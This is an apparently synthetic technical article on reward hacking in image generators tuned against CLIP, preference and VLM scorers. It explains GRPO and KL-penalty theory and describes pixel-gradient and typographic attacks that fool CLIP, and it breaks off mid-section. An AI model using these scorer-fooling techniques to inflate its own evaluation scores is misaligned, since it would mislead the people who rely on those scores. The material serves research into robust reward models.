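# How image generators exploit CLIP and vision-language model rewards

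## How an image generator is trained on an automatic score

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers first train it on a large collection of captioned images, and many then tune it so that its pictures get higher scores from another network, the scorer. The scorer may be CLIP, which measures how well a picture fits a text, or a version of CLIP further trained on people's choices between pictures. It may also be a vision-language model (VLM), which is a language model that takes images as input. With this tuning, the score can keep rising while people like the pictures less, because the generator has learned to produce oversaturated colours, odd textures or written words that the scorer happens to reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, or overoptimisation. The training methods have spread quickly, and *Advances in GRPO for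 Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counted over 200 papers since mid-2025 on one family of them alone.

### From noise to picture

Most generators in this literature are diffusion or flow models. In diffusion training, a program adds random noise to real images and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise $x_T$ and removes a little of it at a time, with the prompt as an extra input, until it arrives at a clean image $x_0$. A flow model works along a straight line between an image $x_0$ and a noise sample $x_1$:

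$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The network learns the velocity along that line, $x_1 - x_0$, and generates an image by following the velocity backwards from noise. Only the starting noise is random. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model used in many recent experiments, takes 40 steps by default, and the scorer usually evaluates only the final image.

### The scorers

CLIP is the ancestor of many of the scorers. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One encoder, $f$, maps an image to a vector; the other, $g$, maps a text to a vector in the same space. Each training step took a batch of $N$ pairs and compared every image with every text. The training raised the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowered that of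 the $N^2 - N$ false ones. The CLIP score of an image $x$ for a prompt $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{CLIP}(x,c) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(c)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(c)\rVert}.$$

CLIP is trained to match each image to its caption within a batch of 32,768 pairs, not to judge whether the picture is good. Its vectors have to carry enough information to tell the right caption from the others, and a six-fingered hand rarely affects that. Radford and colleagues also found that CLIP had learned to read text inside images, which becomes a weakness once a generator can render text.

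The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small model that computes a score from CLIP's image vectors. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used a linear version trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10. The highest-rated images were mostly artwork. The score doesn't depend on the prompt, so an attractive image of the wrong thing gets no penalty.

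Preference-tuned scorers start from CLIP, or from the similar network BLIP, and continue its training on human choices between images made from the same prompt. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are the ones in common use. The usual model of the choices is that of Bradley and Terry, which Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, write in this form:

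$$P(x \succ x' \mid c) = \sigma\big(R(x,c) - R(x',c)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Here $R$ is the score and $P$ is the probability that a person prefers $x$ to $x'$. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(R(x^+,c) - R(x^-,c))$ over pairs in which people chose $x^+$ over $x^-$. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding any constant to the scores of all images for a given prompt would leave it unchanged. Lee and colleagues therefore warn that a scorer may predict human choices accurately even if its scores are a poor measure of how good an image is.

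*Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tests how accurately these scorers predict people's choices. It uses 25,205 choices from a Discord channel where users asked for several images, usually four, and picked one to refine. On 5,000 of those choices, random guessing was right 26.1% of the time, the aesthetic predictor 31.4%, and two large CLIP models about 33%. A CLIP model that Wu and colleagues had tuned on the other choices was right 43.5% of the time, and human judges 42.0%. These are early figures from one community of users, and later scorers had more data, but the low human figure suggests that the choices depend heavily on each user's taste at the time.

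A VLM can judge images in several ways. Black and colleagues asked the VLM LLaVA "what is happening in this image?" and compared its answer with the prompt using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Another design asks the VLM a yes-or-no question, such as whether the image shows what the prompt describes, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. In a third, the VLM fills in a rubric that scores qualities such as composition and fidelity to the prompt. In each case, the VLM can reward only details it can detect, and the reward depends on how the question is worded.

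For narrower tasks, developers use object detectors and text readers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, rewarded correct counting with

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of objects in the prompt and $N_{\text{gen}}$ the number that a detector finds in the image. Three dogs instead of four earn 0.75. For lettering they used $r = \max(1 - N_e/N_{\text{ref}},\, 0)$, in which $N_e$ is the number of single-character edits between the text that the reader found and the text in the prompt, and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is now the length of the latter. These rewards look objective, and people often call them verifiable. A neural network nonetheless does the looking, and neither formula has a term for whether the dogs are pleasant to look at.

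### Ways to raise a score

Some methods, such as guidance, leave the generator's weights unchanged and adjust the image during sampling. At every denoising step, the program computes which change to the half-finished image would raise the score and shifts the image slightly in that direction. A scorer trained only on clean images guides noisy ones poorly, so a variant called universal guidance applies the scorer to the generator's current estimate of the final image. Black and colleagues tested universal guidance with the aesthetic predictor on the prompt "wolf". The mean score over 50 images rose from 5.95 to 6.14, while their own training method reached 6.63 after 20,000 scored images. Each guided image took almost two minutes, compared with four seconds for ordinary sampling.

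A second approach searches over the starting noise $x_T$. DOODL adjusts $x_T$ by following the scorer's gradient back through the whole sampling process, and it has to repeat the search for every new prompt. Best-of-N selection is a cruder method that generates $N$ images, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs no gradient, so it works with any scorer. It can only return images that the unmodified generator could have produced, which limits how strange the winner can be as long as $N$ is modest.

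Training methods change the weights, so that every later image carries the effect at no extra cost. In reward-gradient training, the program treats the sampling process and the scorer as one long differentiable function and backpropagates from the score, through the image, into the generator's weights $\theta$. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, did this for the objective

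$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[\,r(\text{sample}(\theta, c, x_T),\, c)\,\big].$$

Backpropagating through all 50 sampling steps worked, but the gradients tended to explode. Backpropagating through only the last step or last few steps gave better results with less computation. The method raised aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than the policy-gradient training of Black and colleagues, because the gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the score. The gradient doesn't show whether a person would notice or like the change.

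Policy-gradient training updates the model's weights using only one score per finished image, so the scorer can be a detector, a text reader or a VLM accessed through a commercial interface. Since 2025, it has become the main way to train flow models on an automatic score.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

The probability that a diffusion model produces a given image is intractable to compute, because countless paths lead from noise to that image. Black and colleagues avoided this problem with DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), which treats each denoising step as a decision. The decision at step $t$ is based on the prompt $c$, the step number and the current noisy image $x_t$, and it produces the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals the score $r(x_0, c)$.

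The gain is that a single step has a simple distribution. The network outputs a mean, the sampler adds Gaussian noise of known size, and so the probability of the step it took has an exact formula. The gradient of the expected score is then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0, c)\right].$$

The training procedure generates an image, scores it, and shifts the mean of every step towards the step that was randomly sampled, in proportion to the image's score. Black and colleagues first subtracted a running average of the scores for the same prompt from each image's score and divided the result by the standard deviation of those scores, so that images scoring below the average move the weights in the opposite direction.

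Flow models lack the random steps that this scheme depends on. Liu and colleagues supplied them in Flow-GRPO by replacing the deterministic path with a random one:

$$dx_t = \Big(v_t(x_t) - \tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla \log p_t(x_t)\Big)dt + \sigma_t\, dw.$$

The last term adds fresh noise of strength $\sigma_t$. Because time runs backwards from noise to image, the middle term pulls the sample towards more probable noisy images, by just enough to offset the added noise. The images therefore have the same overall distribution at each moment as before, but each path is now random. Liu and colleagues also found that 10 steps per image were enough during training, although they kept the usual 40 for the finished generator.

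The rest of the method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which came from the training of language models. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the loop in general form. For each prompt the generator makes a group of $G$ images from different starting noise, the scorer marks them, and each image receives an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

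The update then makes the steps behind images with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. For each step it tracks the ratio $\rho$ between the step's probability under the new weights and under the old, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big),$$

which removes the incentive to move a probability much beyond a small band in one round. Flow-GRPO subtracts a KL penalty, a cost on the distance between the trained generator and the frozen original, known as the reference model; the optimum of a score with such a penalty has an exact form in theory.

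*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that an image's advantage is the same at every step $t$. This matters for reward hacking because early steps fix the layout and late steps fix the fine detail. If an image scores highest in its group because of a texture that appeared at the end, the update reinforces the layout just as much.

The scorer also affects training only through comparisons between images of the same prompt. *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) bases its analysis on this point. Four images that score 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.26 receive advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and so do four images that score 0.2300, 0.2301, 0.2302 and 0.2303. When all the images in a group show what the prompt asked for, a slight bias in the scorer towards bright colour may decide the whole ranking, and dividing by the standard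 deviation makes the advantages as large as if the scores had differed widely. The effect is weaker in the Flow-GRPO code than in the formula because, according to *CANDOR*, the code divides by the standard deviation of the entire batch of prompts.

### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a score rises while what it was meant to measure declines. Published definitions differ slightly. In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues describe a reward that increases while image quality or diversity declines. Black and colleagues describe a generator that earns high rewards but has moved too far from its original training distribution to be useful. Including diversity broadens the definition. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, image quality did not fall, but the images came to resemble one another. Each image might deserve its score, and a scorer that rates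 one image at a time could not detect the loss of diversity.

An experiment by Black and colleagues is a harder case for the definition. They rewarded Stable Diffusion 1.4 for generating images that made larger JPEG files. Every image was 512 by 512 pixels, so file size depended only on how poorly the image compressed. The prompts were names of animals. At first the generator drew the animals with sharp edges and fine-grained noise, which JPEG compresses poorly. With further training, the animals disappeared and only noise remained.

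Black and colleagues present the JPEG case as overoptimisation, alongside a case in which the generator used written words to make LLaVA misidentify what was in the picture. In the JPEG case the score was accurate, because the file size was measured correctly and noise does make a JPEG large. The training succeeded if large files were the only goal. It counts as a failure only because people also wanted an animal, which the prompt specified but the reward did not measure. Whether the JPEG case is reward hacking therefore depends on what one takes the score to have been for. Either way, a more accurate scorer would have fixed the LLaVA case but not the JPEG case, where the remedy is to add the missing goal or limit how far the generator may drift.

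By contrast, Clark and colleagues deliberately trained a generator so that a standard image classifier would label its pictures of mice as cats. The generator kept the shape of the mouse and gave it a cat-like texture. The classifier was wrong about the animal, but the experiment was meant to produce that error, so it was not reward hacking by the definition above.

Some recent methods reward a generator, without an outside scorer, for how accurately it removes noise from its own images. They assume that it does this best for images that fit the prompt. In *CANDOR*, Lee and colleagues tested this assumption on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Among images of the same prompt, the reward had a correlation of −0.75 with visual complexity. On a benchmark of object counts, colours and positions, it ranked correct images above incorrect ones 48% of the time, slightly below chance. After training on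 this reward, a generator produced plainer pictures, with the mean file size falling from 334 KiB to 213 KiB, and its accuracy on the benchmark fell from 0.69 to 0.47. The denoising error was measured correctly, but it was not a good measure of fidelity to the prompt.

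## Why maximising an imperfect score goes wrong in theory

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An image score becomes a target as soon as a generator is trained to maximise it. The theory of what happens next was first developed for language models, but most of it also applies to images because it uses only the probability and score of each output.

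### Two curves from language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far one can raise an imperfect score before the outputs get worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the answer with the higher gold reward as the better one, then trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those labels. When they tuned a language model to raise a proxy's score, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

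They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. Two formulas fitted the gold reward, one for reinforcement learning and one for best-of-N selection:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted to each curve. Under the first formula, the gold reward peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Under the second, it peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they tested it up to $N = 60{,}000$.

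Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise, and each point gained on the proxy brings an expected gold gain of

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise of equal variance, half the gain in proxy score is real. This noise alone never makes the gold reward go down. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn seen in experiments mainly to outputs outside the range of the proxy's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. An image scorer that had learned to associate vivid colour with appeal could make the same mistake with colours more vivid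 than any in its training data.

Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their downturn was gentler. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered surprisingly little, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

The experiment's main weakness is that the gold reward comes from a network of the same family as the proxies, so the two may share errors that people would notice. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula for the curve also fitted results from language models trained directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward.

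### Maximising the score alone

Gao and colleagues followed their models over a limited distance. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) study where an image generator ends up if nothing constrains its optimisation, and they claim to prove that reward hacking is inevitable.

Their first premise is that training maximises the expected score and nothing else:

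$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(x,c)\big].$$

They also assume that $p$ can be any probability distribution over images, unrestricted by the network's architecture. Finally, they assume that for each prompt $c$, the score is highest at a single image $x^*$, or at a few separate images.

The expected score is a weighted average of image scores, so it can equal the highest score only if every image the generator produces has that score. The optimal generator therefore produces $x^*$ every time, whatever the starting noise. If several images tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is optimal.

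The proof shows that reward hacking is inevitable only in a narrow sense. Jena and colleagues define reward hacking as a generator producing only a very small subset of the possible images, so the proof concerns diversity and would hold even for a perfect score. If $r$ were exactly how much people like an image, the optimal generator would produce the best-liked picture for each prompt every time. The proof doesn't imply that $x^*$ is ugly, so it doesn't establish reward hacking in the wider sense, where the score rises while the images get worse. For that to happen, the score must also be wrong somewhere.

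Clark and colleagues wrote that reward hacking points to deficiencies in the reward. Jena and colleagues disagree and blame the objective itself. Each side is right about a different failure, because the objective alone is enough to produce repetition, but garish colour requires a scorer that overrates it.

Jena and colleagues also explain why one attempted remedy, dropout, failed. Clark and colleagues randomly switched off more than 95% of the scorer's parameters during training, but the generator still collapsed. The scorer's average over these random choices is itself a fixed function of the image, with its own maximum, so the proof still applies. By the same reasoning, averaging several scorers can't preserve diversity by itself, although it may cancel some of their errors.

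The proof applies to fewer cases than Jena and colleagues suggest. They write that it makes no assumption about the training algorithm and covers DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate scorer. But the proof assumes there is no KL penalty, and DPO is derived from an objective that has one. Real networks also can't represent every distribution, and developers stop training long before the optimum. Jena and colleagues acknowledge the network's limit, but they still report severe collapse, even when they trained only a small set of added weights.

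### Adding a KL penalty

The usual safeguard is to charge the generator for moving away from the reference model. For a fixed prompt, training then maximises

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[R(x)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best $p$, define

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta},$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $R(x) = \beta\log\big(p^*(x)/p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

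$$J(p) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $p^*$ is the unique optimum. $p^*$ is close to the reference model when $\beta$ is very large and approaches the collapsed generator of the previous proof as $\beta$ approaches zero.

The constant $Z$ is intractable, but it cancels in a comparison of two images. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, use the resulting ratio to analyse reward hacking:

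$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x_1)-R(x_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose $x_1$ is a garish picture and $x_2$ a good one. The scorer scores the garish picture 0.02 higher, but the reference model produces it 1,000 times less often.

| $\beta$ | Factor gained from the score | Garish picture compared with the good one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.4 | about 135 times rarer |
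| 0.005 | 55 | about 18 times rarer |
| 0.0029 | about 1,000 | about equally common |
| 0.002 | 22,000 | about 22 times commoner |
| 0.001 | 485 million | about 485,000 times commoner |

The score error is the same in every row, but cutting the penalty $\beta$ to a fifth makes the garish picture go from rare to usual, because $\beta$ sits inside an exponential. Protection against a strange image grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, so extremely strange images are more of a risk than their rarity suggests. If the garish picture were a million times rarer than the good one instead of a thousand, the two would become equally common at a $\beta$ of about 0.0014, which is only half the previous value.

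The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the score. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect on $p^*$ as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so a value that works for one scorer may be far too small or too large for another.

He and colleagues infer from the ratio that a penalty can also keep good images rare. The penalty is useful only where the score ranks a worse image above a better one, but it applies everywhere. If two images are equally good and equally scored, but the reference model rarely produces one of them, that image stays rare at the optimum. In a small experiment with clusters of points in place of images, DDPO with a large $\beta$ barely raised the reward, while a small $\beta$ made the points collapse onto a few clusters. Their method, GARDO, therefore penalises only samples whose scores look unreliable.

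The formula describes the model that training would produce if it reached the optimum. In practice, a penalty may do little more than slow training down. In Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments, the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and the KL penalty acted like stopping training early. They warn that this result could be sensitive to training settings.

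### Tiny differences within a group

GRPO adds another problem, because dividing by the group's standard deviation makes tiny score differences count as much as large ones.

*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this normalisation biases the estimate of how much better one image is than another. For a large group of images, it multiplies the true advantage by roughly $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of scores for the prompt. The multiplier is therefore largest for prompts whose images receive nearly the same score.

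A simple calculation shows why this should get worse as training succeeds. Split the score into true quality $q$ and an unrelated error, with spreads $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ within a group. The correlation between the advantages and true quality is

$$\frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}.$$

Early in training, some images show what the prompt asked for and others don't. With $\sigma_q = 0.03$ and $\sigma_e = 0.01$, the correlation between score and true quality is 0.95. Later, nearly all the images fit the prompt. If $\sigma_q$ falls to 0.001 and $\sigma_e$ stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.10, but the advantages are as large as before, so the generator is now learning mostly from the scorer's errors.

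Sun and colleagues describe small score gaps as probably noise. Errors that vary randomly from picture to picture should largely cancel out over thousands of updates. But a consistent preference, such as a slightly higher score for brighter images, pushes the generator in the same direction every time. Amplifying the scorer's errors is therefore most dangerous when they follow a feature that the generator can control.

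Lee and colleagues found that Flow-GRPO's code divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which preserves differences between groups in how far apart their scores are. For example, a batch might hold two groups of four images, one scoring 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the other 0.281, 0.282, 0.283 and 0.284. Dividing within each group would give both the same advantages, from about −1.34 to 1.34. The standard deviation of the whole batch is about 0.081, so the first group gets advantages of up to 1.86 and the second at most 0.019, the same hundredfold difference as between their score gaps.

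Batch-wide division doesn't correct the ranking, so a consistent bias still pushes the generator in the wrong direction, but more slowly. It also relies on scores varying across the batch. CLIP scores differ between prompts, which keeps the divisor large even when the scores within each group are close together. If almost every image gets a perfect score from a lettering reward, the divisor shrinks and magnifies small differences again.

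### Drift away from the reference model's images

Realistic images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and researchers often picture that part as a curved surface, or manifold. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue that preference training moves images off this surface and that this drift is a root cause of reward hacking. They define the surface as the set of images the reference model can produce, so drift occurs when the tuned generator produces an image outside that set.

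The argument starts from the formula for $p^*$. An image with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under $p^*$, however high its score. The ideal optimum therefore only redistributes probability among images that the reference model could already make. Training a flow model, by contrast, changes the velocities that turn noise into an image, which can shift the image itself.

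Han and colleagues prove that if a training update shifts an image in a direction that is partly perpendicular to the surface, a small enough step will take the image off it. The theorem gives a sufficient condition but doesn't show that any particular method meets it. Han and colleagues suspect that FlowDPO, the version of DPO for flow models, does. Its loss reduces the error on preferred images and increases it on rejected ones, and increasing the error pushes the generator away from the rejected images without specifying what it should produce instead.

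Han and colleagues tested the idea on a surface whose exact shape they knew. It lay in three-dimensional space and had two bumps that counted as preferred and a central dip that counted as rejected. They trained every method from the same small flow model for 10,000 steps, then generated 10,000 points and counted how many lay over the preferred regions and how many were within 0.15 of the surface.

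| Method | In the preferred regions | On the surface |
|---|---|---|
| FlowDPO, $\beta = 1$ | 92% | 0% |
| FlowDPO, $\beta = 10$ | 76.7% | 3.2% |
| FlowDPO, $\beta = 100$ | 43.4% | 88.2% |
| FlowDPO with a KL penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 51.7% | 87.4% |
| Training only on preferred examples | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| ThermoDPO-weighted, $\beta = 1$ | 92.7% | 92.2% |

With the weakest constraint to stay near the reference model, FlowDPO moved nearly every point to a preferred region but left none on the surface. Simply training on the preferred examples did almost as well as ThermoDPO-weighted, Han and colleagues' own method, which adds a term that anchors the model to preferred examples. A model can therefore satisfy preferences without drifting.

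They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on preference pairs for lettering. FlowDPO raised the lettering score from 0.59 to 0.70, but accuracy on a benchmark of objects and their arrangement fell from 0.63 to 0.46. The score from HPSv3, a preference scorer not used in training, fell from 8.68 to 6.83. ThermoDPO-weighted raised all three scores, and people who compared images for 30 prompts generally preferred its visual quality. These results fit the drift account, but they measure scores and preferences, not distance from a surface, and nobody knows where that surface is for real images.

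"Root cause" is too strong. The experiments use fixed sets of preference pairs, and Han and colleagues leave training on newly generated images, as in Flow-GRPO, to future work. A generator can also exploit a score without leaving the surface, as in the worked example, where the garish picture was rare under the reference model but possible. Han and colleagues also accept that leaving the surface can be an improvement when the reference model is weak.

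The definition also has a mathematical problem. A smooth flow that starts from Gaussian noise gives some probability density to every possible image, so strictly speaking no image is outside its range. It makes more sense to read "off the surface" as "in a region the reference model almost never samples". The drift account then agrees with the formula for $p^*$, in which a high enough score can outweigh extreme rarity.

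### What the theory leaves open

None of these results predicts which visual features a generator will exploit. The formula for $p^*$ takes the score as given, so it shows what happens if garish pictures earn an extra 0.02. Finding out whether they do, and whether extra lettering or a blurred background earns more, requires examining the scorer.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers a general explanation called the proxy compression hypothesis. People care about many qualities at once, and a scorer compresses them into one number, so very different outputs can receive the same score. Training then favours whichever high-scoring features are easiest to produce. The paper gives high-contrast image artefacts as an example. The hypothesis helps explain a failure after someone has seen it, but it can't rank possible failures in advance because nobody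 has an independent measure of how easy a feature is for a particular generator to produce.

It is just as uncertain when optimisation will start to go wrong. Gao and colleagues fitted the constants in their curves to results they had already measured, and those results came from language models. Distance from the reference model doesn't translate into a number of training steps either. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N selection for a similar gain in the gold reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that earlier research often takes the proxy as given, without asking how much divergence the proxy's preference data can support.

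The training method probably affects the timing too. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an earlier hypothesis that reward-gradient training is more prone to hacking because it uses the scorer's gradients directly. We can't test this with the formula for $p^*$, since every method that maximises the same objective has the same optimum. The methods differ in the route the generator takes towards that optimum and how far it has got when training stops.

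The theory also does not show whether people would notice the exploited feature. An adversarial perturbation, a small computed change to the pixels, can alter a network's output while the picture looks the same to a person. An image with such a change and an image with an oversaturated sky are equivalent in the formula if they have the same score and the same probability under the reference model.

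## What fools the scorers on fixed images

The most direct way to find a scorer's errors is to test it without a generator. Researchers change something in an image that shouldn't make it fit the prompt any better, then check whether the score rises. They also compare the scores of images that differ mainly in one respect, such as the amount of detail or the apparent race of the person shown.

### How a gradient on pixels raises a CLIP score

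A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels consists of 338,688 numbers, the red, green and blue values of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. CLIP's image encoder is a differentiable function of those numbers, so anyone who has its weights can backpropagate from the score $s(x,c)$ of an image $x$ for a prompt $c$ to the pixels. This gives the slope of the score, $\partial s/\partial x_i$, for each number. A program then raises the numbers with a positive slope, lowers those with a negative slope, and repeats the process with the altered image.

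If no number may move by more than $\varepsilon$, the best small step is $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\partial s/\partial x_i)$, and the score rises by about

$$s(x+\delta,c) - s(x,c) \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

The sum explains why an invisible change may be enough to fool the scorer. Suppose changing one number by one brightness level shifts the score by only a five-millionth on average. Changing every number by two levels in the right direction then adds about 0.14, while random changes of the same size would almost entirely cancel out. That gain is large because even a picture and caption that match well typically have a CLIP score of only about 0.3.

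Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, used such gradients to make a single image that matched the titles of ten famous paintings. They maximised the lowest of the ten scores,

$$\min_{k}\ s(x, c_k),$$

so each step raised the score for whichever title was furthest behind. After 1,000 steps from random pixels, the image scored 0.54 or 0.55 on every title. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 on their own titles. A person sees none of the ten paintings in the image. It also scored well on related captions that Freiberger and colleagues had not targeted.

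They attribute the result to the modality gap. CLIP places images and texts in somewhat separate regions of its vector space, so a real picture can't get very close to its caption, but pixel patterns unlike any real picture don't have this limit. Narrowing the gap made the fooling images less effective, which supports this explanation. They also started from an existing picture and kept every pixel value within a fixed distance of the original. This reached 0.45 to 0.49 but failed when they allowed only very small changes, so matching ten titles at once takes larger changes than adversarial attacks usually need.

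More recent attacks are designed to keep the image looking good. *FoCLIP* (2025) includes visual quality in its objective and reports an average rise of 27.3% in the CLIP score. Converting the altered images to greyscale cut their scores by 63.2% on average, compared with 8.5% for the originals, which means much of the gain depended on exact colour values.

### Two brightness levels are enough to reverse a ranking

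In *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, Ganz and Elad (2024) tested whether small perturbations can make CLIP rank bad images above good ones. The good images were edits made with Imagic, then a strong tool for changing photographs according to written instructions. The bad ones were pure noise and the unedited photographs, which didn't show the requested change. The perturbations, limited to 2/255 of the full brightness range, lowered the scores of the good images and raised those of the bad ones.

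| Images | CLIP, before | CLIP, after attack | Hardened CLIP, before | Hardened CLIP, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by Imagic | 0.3031 | 0.2053 | 0.2016 | 0.1951 |
| Unedited photographs | 0.2740 | 0.3547 | 0.1811 | 0.1866 |
| Noise | 0.2033 | 0.3037 | 0.0905 | 0.0959 |

Before the attack, plain CLIP ranked noise, unedited photographs and edited photographs sensibly. After all three were perturbed, the noise and the unedited photographs both scored far higher than the edited ones. The noise now scored almost exactly what the edited photographs had scored before the attack, and the unedited photographs scored higher still.

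Plain CLIP also made mistakes without an attack. Ganz and Elad blended the edited images with varying amounts of random noise and found that CLIP scored noisier versions higher, up to a weight of 0.45. Their printed formula applies this weight to the clean image, but their description of the result fits only if the weight is the share of noise.

The researchers trained the hardened model in the table themselves. They trained CLIP's image encoder to keep matching perturbed photographs to their captions, and to give low scores to images made by adjusting random pixels to raise the score. After the attack, the model still ranked the edited images above the unedited ones, but their lead shrank from 0.0205 to 0.0085.

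Optimising images for the hardened model's score also produced recognisable pictures. With the largest version, 50 gradient steps from random pixels gave images with a Fréchet Inception distance of 23.4, slightly better than the original DALL-E's 27.5. This distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. By 2024, diffusion models did much better than both. Still, images that scored high with the hardened model were realistic far more often than images that scored high with plain CLIP.

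*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports a similar gain in finding pictures that resemble a given one. After a perturbation of at most 4/255, an adversarially trained CLIP encoder still retrieved pictures of the right subject, while two other similarity measures, DreamSim-Ensemble and LipSim, did not. The test used no prompts or preference scores, so it doesn't show whether PickScore or HPSv2 would become equally stable if built on such an encoder.

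### Written words

A typographic attack fools CLIP without using gradients. When someone sticks a handwritten label on an object, CLIP classifies the object as whatever is written on the label. Goh and colleagues described this attack in 2021, as Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) recount in *Not What You Asked For*. Words visible in a picture often repeat its caption, so reading them would have helped CLIP match pictures to captions during training.

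Iranmanesh and Liu also summarise later work, called Dyslexify, which traced the effect to a small set of attention heads in the later layers of the image encoder. An attention head copies information from some parts of the image to others, and these heads copy information about visible text into the vector that CLIP compares with the prompt. Switching them off makes the model more resistant to the effect without retraining, but some errors remain.

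*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test on real photographs. Nine contributors photographed objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The 1,162 images cover 660 kinds of object. For each image, the test compared CLIP's score for the object's name with its score for the written word, so random guessing would be right half the time. As a control, Westerhoff and colleagues painted over the words and left the notes in place.

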